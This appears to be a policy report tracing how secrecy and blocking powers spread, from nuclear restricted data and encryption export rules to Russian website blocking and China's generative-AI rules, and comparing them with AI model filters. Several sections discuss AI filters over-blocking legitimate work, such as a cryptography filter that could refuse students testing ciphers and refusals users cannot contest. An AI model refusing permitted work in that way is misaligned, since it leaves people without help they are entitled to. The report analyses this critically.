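Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. Probably the most important of these results showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A history of classification that the paper quotes suggests that the German effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

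Some historians doubt this, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle correctly blamed impurities for the bad measurement and the army still preferred heavy water. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb fuel, and the use of that fuel to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is restricted without any official's decision, whereas a government document is ordinarily classified only when an official marks it as secret. The definition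 makes no exception for a private citizen who has never seen a secret file.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the Act, soon applied it to the press. In 1950 it made *Scientific American* cut technical passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had helped design the first atomic bombs. It also had 3,000 printed copies burned. The magazine's publisher objected that the deleted material was already public.

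Bethe sided with the government in the best-known case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out without access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March.

The government's lawyers argued that even public information could become secret once someone had "synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Bethe stated that the article described concepts missing from the open literature. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) agreed and said that writing the article had taken skill, because the author had to recognize which facts mattered and ask the right questions. Warren thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind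 alleys", but doubted that anyone could use it as a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build.

Warren then reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article and damaged press freedom, but that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. When one error is bad enough, almost any probability of it justifies a block, as with a company's low classifier threshold. Warren did not estimate the probability, and he decided against appointing a panel of experts to advise him because he thought it would only add more opinions.

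The opinions already before Judge Warren conflicted. According to statements printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and many competent scientists could have worked it out from public sources. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the injunction also barred him from discussing the article's contents or confirming what others published. When the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries to look for the same information, Knoll could not say whether the reporter had found it. Warren had written that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. That is probably true, but the injunction made its own merits hard to debate.

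Warren reconsidered the injunction in June, after a closed hearing, and left it in force. In September a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained similar material. The government then dropped the case. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the article appeared that November.

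Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017 have since announced tests of one, and nobody has publicly traced either programme to Morland's article. This suggests that officials exaggerated the article's danger, though a foreign weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose that it had used it.

Secrecy may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries are confirmed to have them, and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one. They credit secrecy with some of this, though they call its success indirect. The scarcity of bomb fuel has probably done more, since a group that knows the design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium.

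The government has mostly confined its power over restricted data to nuclear technology. There is no well-known case of it stopping someone from arguing about nuclear policy in general terms. But in 1981 Congress also let the Energy Department restrict some unclassified information about how nuclear sites are built and guarded.

Officials also abused secrecy over their own files. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo ordered that documents on experiments with human subjects stay secret if releasing them might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to lawsuits. The order censored no private author, but it kept people who had been harmed from finding out what the government had done to them. The memo became widely known only in the 1990s. This supports the critics' point about secrecy more than their point about topics, because officials never had to justify withholding the documents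 to anyone who could check whether they contained nuclear secrets.

### Ciphers, patents and export licences

Few people outside governments studied cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, until university researchers and small companies took it up in the 1970s. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that strong civilian ciphers would spread abroad and stop it from reading foreign messages.

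Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office must keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent when a defence agency finds that publishing the invention would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have never taken government money. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison for up to two years. Each order normally lasts a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency asks.

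In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent and Trademark Office sent secrecy orders to two sets of civilian inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The government lifted Davida's order in June, after his chancellor protested publicly. The order against Nicolai's group, which had no university to support it, stayed in force until October. Neither invention is known to have harmed national security after its release.

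The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, described the Davida order as a mistake by mid-level staff. But he also suggested that the agency might need authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. Congress never granted it. The episode supports the critics' premise about precedent, since an official saw a power over one dangerous subject and wanted it for another. But he would have needed a new law to get it, because the Atomic Energy Act was limited to atomic energy.

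The Invention Secrecy Act isn't limited to particular subjects, and agencies have used it widely. A 1971 list of technologies for them to review included solar cells more than 20% efficient. Inventions on the list were not automatically made secret, but the list shows that a test of harm to national security can reach far beyond weapons. In recent years more than 5,000 secrecy orders have been in force at a time, mostly on government-funded work. Outsiders can't read the inventions, so they can't tell how many of the orders are justified.

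Inman then tried persuasion. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote, arguing that the NSA had not shown that the research did any harm.

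Some authors took part for several years, but the arrangement faded, and it could not keep a paper secret once somebody disagreed. In 1989 Xerox shelved a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet, and no disaster followed. The review of papers resembles the voluntary review of AI models under the executive order of June 2026, but a professor in 1981 risked much less by refusing than an AI company does now, because no official could have shut down a mathematics department by letter.

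The export rules were stronger and lasted longer. American law classed encryption as a munition, so sending strong encryption software abroad required a licence from the State Department. Posting its source code online could count as an export. Mark and Scher recount that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged the rules in court, arguing that they prevented him from teaching his encryption method or presenting it at conferences. Printed books were exempt, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its code as a book, which volunteers abroad then scanned.

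Companies could fairly easily export software that used 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search on the 128-bit keys that Americans could use domestically would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> times as long, far longer than the age of the universe. Foreign customers could see that the exported software was weaker, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

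President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list in 1996, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits on ordinary products. These changes set back intelligence agencies, because strong encryption protects criminals and spies, but encryption also made online banking and shopping safe enough for ordinary use.

The weak encryption made for export remained a security risk long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many web servers and browsers into using this old encryption, which companies had never removed. About a third of the secure websites they scanned were vulnerable to the attack, which they called FREAK.

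These controls never became a power over political speech, but they came to affect far more people even though the list of restricted subjects didn't grow. In the 1970s a rule on encryption mostly concerned armies and embassies, but by the mid-1990s the same rule applied to anyone who sold a web browser. A filter on advanced biology or hacking could also come to affect more people if ordinary doctors and programmers begin to rely on AI for work that only specialists once did.

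### Two papers on bird flu

The Federation of American Scientists had urged Warren to let the two sides in the *Progressive* case settle out of court, because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA (the joining of genes from different organisms). A similar dispute arose in 2011 over influenza.

By December 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. That month, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of the laboratories' papers but leave out the mutations and methods. The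 board feared that someone could use the full papers to make a pandemic virus.

It had no power to stop publication, and the journals would consider the cuts only if scientists who needed the details could get them. This early attempt at vetted access failed for practical reasons. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Export controls exempt published research, but the withheld details might have needed a licence before a foreign laboratory could see them.

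At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence. It learned that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and that knowing the mutations might help health authorities recognize dangerous strains in poultry. Members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the meeting had been designed to produce that result. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

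Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and needed a licence under European rules. He applied under protest, and they granted it in April. His institute then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence, but in 2013 a district court ruled that the exemption for basic research did not apply. European virologists protested that many papers on listed pathogens might need a licence if the ruling stood. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been needed, because one had already been granted. The export rule was written for shipments of equipment and materials, but officials had applied it to a scientific article, much as the encryption rules had been applied to source code.

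No known outbreak or attack has come from either paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are very rare and even a low risk of a pandemic would matter. American controls later expanded from advice on two papers to conditions on research funding, though they still applied only to biology. In 2012 the government introduced reviews for experiments with 15 dangerous agents, and in 2014 it began a three-year pause in funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses.

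In 2012 a reader needed considerable training to follow the papers' methods sections, but a language model can now explain them to a beginner. An official could therefore think the board was right to release the papers and still want a model to refuse some questions about them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which uses different mathematics.

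Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but the December weaknesses do, which is a good reason to treat them differently. Banks and hospitals can't replace their encryption quickly, and a published method would give attackers a head start.

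The NSA appears to have asked AI companies to pause some research, which goes further than asking for discretion. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

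The same sources said the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to see their own work once the government had classified it. That would bring cryptography close to the born-secret rule that Inman wanted but Congress never granted.

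OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail, because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. For a similar reason, Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, objects to slowing the work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. The joint statement cites the article and likewise says that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

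Delay can still be useful, as it was for hacking tools that open-weight models matched within months. Defenders can use the time to switch from the weak cryptography to existing replacements. But a long pause would also delay the discovery of other weaknesses that foreign laboratories may be about to find. One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

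Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to silence and everyone else is guessing. He fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems. Outsiders may also guess correctly. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on a common family of elliptic curves. If he is right, the guidance gave foreign codebreakers the same clue, just as the missing physics papers had given one to Flerov.

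Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. No public evidence shows that it did. But an agency that breaks codes benefits when other people don't know a code is weak, so it is poorly placed to decide alone when to tell them.

The joint statement also announced that Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their models "to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography". The purpose of this filter closely matches one of the rules that Reuters' sources described. If the companies agreed it with the NSA, it is a required filter. But they had their own reasons to add it, and the statement does not mention any request. SpeechMap's complaint about Fable, that outsiders can't tell a company's choice from an official demand, applies here too.

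Such a filter could easily block too much. Cryptographers test whether a cipher is safe by trying to break it, so a student checking a new design asks many of the questions an attacker would. In June, Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classified testing encryption protocols as low-risk, and it would be useful to know whether it still does.

### What kept some of these powers narrow

The controls differed in how far they spread and in what the people they affected could do about them:

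| Control | Legally binding? | How those affected could resist | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted nuclear data | Yes | Defend the case in court | To some unclassified information about nuclear sites |
| Invention secrecy | Yes | Appeal to officials or protest publicly | To technologies well outside weapons |
| NSA review of papers | No | Publish anyway | It faded |
| Encryption export rules | Yes | Sue, lobby or publish a book | To ordinary commercial software |
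| Advice on the H5N1 papers | No | Publish anyway, or revise and ask again | To research funding and more pathogens |
| Pause on AI cryptography research, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly to what customers may ask a model |

None of these controls grew into a general power to control political opinion. This is the best historical evidence for the safety advocates' view that limits on technical knowledge can stay confined to technical subjects for decades. It is less reassuring for scientists and engineers, because most of the controls spread to neighbouring research.

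A precise legal definition seems to have helped. Nobody could plausibly call a voice scrambler an atomic weapon, so Inman would have needed a new law to control it as one. The phrase "harm to national security" set no such limit. For that reason, the vague last item in Amodei's November list, "other key national security risks", looks like a mistake, and Anthropic's earlier list of four risks looks safer.

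It also mattered that the people affected knew about the restriction and had help, Davida from his chancellor, Knoll from his lawyers and the software industry from its lobbyists. AI companies have lawyers and lobbyists too, but a user who gets a refusal has no order to show to someone who might help.

### Publishing a document and answering a question

A rule limiting what an AI may answer restricts people less than the injunction restricted Knoll, who could not print the article anywhere or even discuss its contents. Someone Claude refuses to answer can look elsewhere and publish what they find without risking prison.

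Answers can also be more dangerous than documents. Warren found that Morland's article contained concepts missing from the public record, but he also considered the skill needed to put the public facts together. A good model can supply that skill to anyone. This is a reasonable argument, particularly in biology, for filtering some answers that a magazine would be free to print. But the government's theory in 1979, that public facts can become secret when someone combines them, has no obvious limit when applied to a chatbot, because nearly every answer combines public facts. Officials would need to show that a particular combination gives real help to someone trying to cause harm.

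Courts and boards also reviewed documents one at a time. Warren read numerous affidavits about a single article, and the H5N1 board spent months on two papers. A classifier makes the same kind of judgement millions of times a day with no arguments from either side, so its designers can't give each case the attention Warren gave his, even if they share his caution.

Leaks ended the older disputes, but they may not end a filter. Once a Madison newspaper had printed Hansen's letter, the injunction against *The Progressive* served no purpose, and the government dropped the case within days. A filter keeps blocking new users after the information is public, so it can stay in use for years after its justification is gone, as export-grade encryption did.

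In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads, announced a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The agency could not share its secrets as training data, so its experts listed warning signs that separate work on a bomb from ordinary interest in nuclear power, medicine or policy. The classifier's subject is as narrow as the Atomic Energy Act could make it. But the list is not public, and a student who is refused an answer about reactor fuel cannot find out which warning sign the question matched, or ask a judge whether that sign belongs on the list.

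## Internet blocking lists and pandemic misinformation laws

The controls on nuclear, cryptographic and virus research affected few people outside those fields. Rules for ordinary websites and social media posts are a harder test of whether safety restrictions spread, because a system that can block a page about drugs can also block a newspaper. Russia built such a system to protect children and was using it against opposition news sites within two years. Blocklists in Australia and Britain had more limited problems. During the pandemic, several governments went beyond blocking and made it a crime to spread false information about the disease.

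### Russia's website register

In July 2012 Russia passed a child-protection law that let officials have websites blocked without a court order. The law covered child pornography, the production and distribution of drugs, and methods of suicide, according to *New Rules for Internet* (Richter, 2012). When a government agency found such a page, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, entered it in a register and notified the company hosting the site. If neither the host nor the owner acted, internet providers had 24 hours to block the site's network address or risk losing their licences.

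From the start, the register covered anything a court had banned as well as those three subjects. Courts had been banning "extremist" texts for years, and the Justice Ministry already kept a list of them. The idea of suppressing political material therefore predated the register, which gave the government a fast way to send an official's decision to every provider in the country.

Parliament then kept adding subjects:

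| Date | What officials could now have blocked |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Child pornography, drugs, methods of suicide |
| By July 2014 | Information about child victims of crime, illegal gambling |
| December 2013 | Calls for riots, "extremist activities" or unauthorized gatherings |
| November 2017 | Material from foreign organizations that the government calls "undesirable" |
| March 2019 | "Untruthful socially significant information", and "blatant disrespect" for the state |
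| 2022 | Websites of people and groups labelled "foreign agents" |
| March 2024 | Information about how to get around the blocks |

Roskomnadzor's *The Unified Register* gives the dates of several of these laws. The Russian Federation's *Federal Law No. 149-FZ of July 27, 2006*, as amended to July 2014, contains the first two additions. The two bans of March 2019 appear in Richter's *False information amendments made* (2019) and its companion note. Freedom House describes the Justice Ministry's power over foreign agents' sites, which it can use without a court decision.

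The decisive change came in December 2013, when parliament added a separate Article 15.3 to the same information law. The article let the Prosecutor General order political material blocked through the same regulator and providers. Officials gained this power through new legislation, not by stretching the definition of drugs or suicide to cover protest. The bill had its first reading on December 17 and passed on December 20, according to Richter and Richter's *Regulation of Online Content in the Russian Federation* (2015). Tech Against Terrorism's *The Online Regulation Series 2021* (2021) says the article was originally meant for extremism and has expanded significantly since.

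### Jokes, shared addresses and opposition news

Even the original categories were used to block harmless material. Google went to court over a YouTube video in which a girl used make-up to imitate cut veins, and lost because the judges considered the title suicide information. Drug officials also blocked "The Rastaman Tales", a collection of comic folk stories about cannabis that was on sale as a book.

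That block also took down a site about electronic publishing run by Vladimir Kharitonov, who had nothing to do with the stories. The two sites shared an American hosting company and a network address, and the providers blocked the address. Kharitonov's site stayed offline from December 2012 until March 2013, and the Russian courts refused to show him the decision. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that the law did not protect people like him from arbitrary blocking. A Slovak research group told the court that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million internet resources by June 2017, 97% of them by accident. The judges accepted that millions of sites had been blocked only because they shared an address with another site, though they did not adopt the 97% figure.

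By contrast, the authorities blocked opposition news under Article 15.3 deliberately. On March 13, 2014, three days before the referendum on Crimea joining Russia, the Prosecutor General asked Roskomnadzor to block the opposition sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and *Ezhednevny Zhurnal*, an online daily. Roskomnadzor blocked them the next day. The prosecutor complained that the sites showed a "uniform thematic trend" towards covering unlawful public events. Two of them had published approving coverage of people on trial over a 2012 protest, which the prosecutor treated as a call to join illegal demonstrations.

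The owners couldn't fix the problem because nobody told them which pages were illegal. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion who founded Kasparov.ru, guessed that an image was the problem, replaced it and asked for the site to be unblocked, but got no answer. Moscow courts rejected all three owners' complaints after checking only that officials had acted within their powers. In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the prosecutor's reading of the protest articles "had no basis in fact" and that blocking the entire sites pursued no legitimate aim. It also criticized the law for not requiring a judge's approval or notice to the owners.

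The ruling was one of four that the court issued against Russian website blocking on the same day, as Voorhoof (2020) describes in *ECtHR*. The rulings came six years after the sites were blocked and changed little. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, when the company behind *Ezhednevny Zhurnal* opened a replacement site, Roskomnadzor blocked it under the 2014 request, saying the content was "identical". The European Court also ruled against Russia over that block.

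In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Roskomnadzor told news outlets to use only official Russian sources about the war and objected to the word "invasion". *Limiting freedom of the media in times of war* (Richter, 2022) reports that officials then used Article 15.3 against the radio station Ekho Moskvy, the television channel Dozhd, the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* and others. By 2025 the authorities had blocked more than 236,000 sources for alleged "fakes" about the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025).

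Blocking also became harder to see. The full register was never public, but at first anyone could look up a particular site. Since the "sovereign internet" law of 2019, providers have had to install state equipment that lets the authorities block sites directly, without listing them. Human Rights Watch noted that this equipment could also block everything except approved sites, though experts said officials were not yet using it that way. CNews reported in *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026) that in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of mobile internet sessions in Russia were restricted to such "white lists". Officials have again cited safety, defending mobile restrictions as protection against Ukrainian drones.

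This history supports the critics' premise that filtering machinery works on any topic. It also weakens the reassurance drawn from nuclear secrecy, where a precise legal definition seemed to keep the power narrow. Russia's first three categories were fairly precise, but Parliament expanded blocking beyond them by passing another law. Still, a government that was already prosecuting protesters might well have built a blocking system without starting from child protection. The register probably made political censorship faster and easier, but nobody can say whether that censorship would have happened without it.

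Public statistics would not have been much of a warning either. Richter and Richter cite an official report from December 2014 in which 91% of the register's 45,700 entries concerned drugs, child pornography or suicide. In the first half of that year, Roskomnadzor blocked only 85 sites as extremist at prosecutors' request. Anyone judging the system by its totals would have concluded that it was still mostly protecting children, though Roskomnadzor had already blocked three of the country's best-known opposition sites. The refusal statistics that SpeechMap wants from AI companies could mislead in the same way.

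### Australia's leaked blocklist

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) kept a secret list of banned web pages for makers of filtering software, which parents could choose to install. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, wanted internet providers to block the listed pages for everyone. In March 2009, while providers were testing this blocking, WikiLeaks published what it said was the list.

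The leaked version listed 2,395 web pages, according to ZDNet's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist*. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* found two bus companies, a dental surgery, a tour operator and the betting company Betfair on it. Conroy denied that it was ACMA's list. But a manager at the dental surgery told Gelineau (2009), in *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*, that ACMA had confirmed the surgery's site was on the official list. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* gives a plausible explanation, which is that the leak contained the official list plus entries from a software company or from older versions. The leak is therefore good evidence that some lawful businesses were listed, but it can't show how many.

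Conroy later said that criminals had hacked the dentist's site and put banned material on it. If so, ACMA may have been right to list the page but wrong to keep it listed after the owner had removed the material. A secret list makes such mistakes last longer, because the owner may not know the page is on it. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia, owners who did find out could not appeal.

The OpenNet Initiative records that ACMA also banned some pages on WikiLeaks because they linked to sites on Denmark's blocklist. The ban had a practical reason, since a leaked list of abuse sites can serve as a directory for people looking for them. Publishing Australia's own list would have created the same risk. But the ban left the public with no lawful way to check whether the Danish list contained mistakes.

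After years of opposition, Conroy dropped the proposed mandatory filter in November 2012, and the large providers agreed to block a much narrower Interpol list of child-abuse sites. To require this, the government relied on section 313 of the Telecommunications Act, an older provision that obliged providers to help agencies enforce the law but didn't mention child abuse or websites.

Other agencies could use it too. In 2013 the corporate regulator asked providers to block a fraudulent investment site by its network address, which also blocked about 1,200 unrelated sites, including that of a community education group in Melbourne. The regulator then found that an earlier request had blocked about 250,000 sites, though it said nearly all had no real content. Parliament had in effect refused one broad blocking power while officials were developing another from a sentence in an existing law.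 The US commerce secretary used export controls against Fable 5 in much the same way.

### A British list that stayed close to its purpose

British internet companies set up the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996 to handle reports of child sexual abuse images. Its analysts compare reported images with British law and give providers a list of pages to block. No law required providers to use the list, but in 2006 a Home Office minister told them all to have blocking in place by the end of 2007 and hinted at legislation if they refused. By the definitions used for AI, the list began as a voluntary filter, and providers later came under informal pressure to adopt it.

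The Internet Watch Foundation made its best-known error in December 2008, when it added a Wikipedia page to its blocking list. The page was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original cover shows a naked girl. *Some thoughts on the IWF / Wikipedia debacle* (McIntyre, 2008) explains that most British providers blocked the page and that the block also stopped many people from editing Wikipedia at all. Five days later the foundation took the page off its list. It still thought the image might be illegal but cited the context, the age of the picture and its wide availability. In a statement quoted by The Register (2008), the foundation admitted that "our efforts have had the opposite effect".

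Some lawyers thought the foundation had been right to list the page, and Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* called removing it the real mistake. The disagreement was about an image near the boundary of the foundation's subject, not an attempt to extend the list to politics or religion. According to McIntyre (2009), in *IWF Annual Report*, the foundation promised to review its procedures. It later had a retired High Court judge lead inspections of its work.

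The foundation corrected this listing quickly because Wikipedia is famous and its editors noticed at once. A small site might have waited much longer. The list is secret, for the same good reason as Denmark's, so few people can check it for errors, which may partly explain why few are known.

The list stayed narrow, but the blocking technology was later used on other material. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT, the country's largest internet provider, to use its child-abuse blocking system against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT objected, but it could hardly argue that blocking was impossible when it was already blocking child-abuse material. Courts have since ordered providers to block many more piracy sites. This fits Balkin's warning that the ability to filter attracts new demands. An important difference is that a judge hears the evidence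 before each new kind of block and publishes the reasons.

### Making pandemic falsehoods a crime

Governments had good reason to worry about false claims in 2020, since people who believed in fake cures could die. In the United States, officials mostly pressed social media companies to remove posts, which led to the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri*. Several other countries threatened the people who made the claims.

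Hungary's parliament widened the crime of scaremongering in March 2020. The new provision set a penalty of up to five years in prison for publicly stating a falsehood, or distorting a true fact, in a way that could obstruct the government's response to an emergency. In May police took two men from their homes over Facebook posts. One, a supporter of an opposition party, had written about a local hospital emptying its beds. The other had criticized the lockdown and called the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, a dictator. Police released both within hours, and neither went on trial. The Constitutional Court upheld the law that summer but interpreted it as covering only deliberate falsehoods about facts, not critical opinions.

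That reading would have protected both men, but only after officers had searched their homes. The offence also outlasted the pandemic. It applies during any "special legal order", and the government declared a new one in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine.

In March 2020 the Philippines passed a temporary emergency act that set a penalty of up to two months in prison for spreading false information about COVID-19 that was "clearly geared to promote chaos, panic, anarchy, fear, or confusion". In April police in Cebu arrested Maria Victoria Beltran, an artist who had joked on Facebook that the city was now the centre of the epidemic "in the whole Solar System". A court later dismissed the case. The act expired after three months, but prosecutors could still use an older law against publishing false news that endangers public order.

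Thailand imposed the broadest ban and dropped it the fastest. A rule of July 2021 prohibited messages that might frighten people, even if they were true, and let the telecommunications regulator order providers to cut off the sender's internet address. Media companies sued, the Civil Court in Bangkok suspended the rule on August 6, and the government withdrew it a few days later.

Unlike the Hungarian and Philippine laws, a filter that blocks help with weapons doesn't require officials to decide what is true. Scientists changed their advice on masks within weeks in 2020, so a rule against false claims could have punished people who were right before the advice changed. A working method for growing a pathogen stays dangerous even if official opinion changes. The European Code of Practice's category of harmful manipulation is the part of AI regulation closest to these laws.

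### Comparing the cases

| Case | Secrecy | Independent review | Definition | Political setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, website blocking | List mostly secret, later blocks unlisted | Domestic courts deferred to officials | Fairly narrow, then very broad | Authoritarian | Spread to protest, news and war reporting |
| Australia, ACMA list | Secret until the leak | No appeal | Broad | Democracy | Listed lawful businesses; mandatory plan dropped |
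| Britain, child-abuse list | Secret | Little at first, inspections later | Narrow | Democracy | Stayed close to its purpose; technology reused |
| Hungary, scaremongering law | Public law | Court narrowed it | Broad | One dominant party | Police detained critics; outlasted the pandemic |
| Philippines, emergency act | Public law | Court dismissed a case | Broad | Democracy with a government hostile to critics | Expired after three months |
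| Thailand, July 2021 rule | Public rule | Court suspended it | Very broad | Military-backed government | Withdrawn within days |

The British list was as secret as the Australian one but stayed much closer to its purpose, so secrecy alone does not explain which powers spread. Secrecy mainly affected how long mistakes lasted and who could find them. A narrow definition seems to have helped in Britain, where almost everyone agrees on what the list is for, but it did not help in Russia, where no court or opposition party could stop Parliament from adding another definition.

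The Thai court showed that independent review can work even under an unfriendly government. Speed mattered as much as independence. The Bangkok judges acted within about a week, while the judges in Strasbourg took six years. An AI filter would be harder to challenge in either court, because the people affected might not be able to read its rules or tell what it had blocked. The Thai media companies could read the rule they were challenging, and Kasparov at least knew that his site was gone.

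### The problem of choosing cases

These cases cannot show how often safety restrictions spread, because most of them are famous for having gone wrong. Suppose five blocking powers turned into political censorship. Their stories would be the same whether governments had created ten such powers or 500, but the share that became censorship would be 50% in the first case and 1% in the second. A rate of 50% should make critics of AI filters very worried.

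The opposite bias also exists, because a badly run secret list can look well run if nobody leaks it. Australia's errors became public because somebody leaked its list. This report includes the British list because it stayed narrow, so its success is no more representative than Russia's failure. The six cases also differ in definition, courts and politics all at once, so it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered.

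A fairer study would start by listing every blocking power that a group of countries adopted in a set period, such as the 2000s, before looking at what happened to any of them. Researchers would then record what each power covered at the start and after ten years, and whether any expansion came from a new law, a looser reading of the old one or an unpublished request. Secret lists would still leave gaps, but researchers could count them as unknown instead of assuming they had stayed narrow.

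## Political refusals in chatbots: China's rules and pressure from other governments

Russia's website register covered political speech only after parliament had added new subjects to it. China's rules for generative AI covered political speech from the day they took effect, August 15, 2023, so they can't show whether a narrow safety rule expands to other subjects. They are still evidence of what a government can get AI companies to build, and researchers have since measured what the resulting models refuse.

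### How a Chinese chatbot wins approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. It also bans obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. A company could not determine from the text whether a joke about a provincial governor harms the nation's image.

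Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates, so it can't simply blame the user who typed the question. Balkin thought a company had more reason to defend speech that it publishes itself. Under these rules, though, being the publisher mainly exposes the company to punishment. Officials can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, and a violation that amounts to a crime can lead to prosecution.

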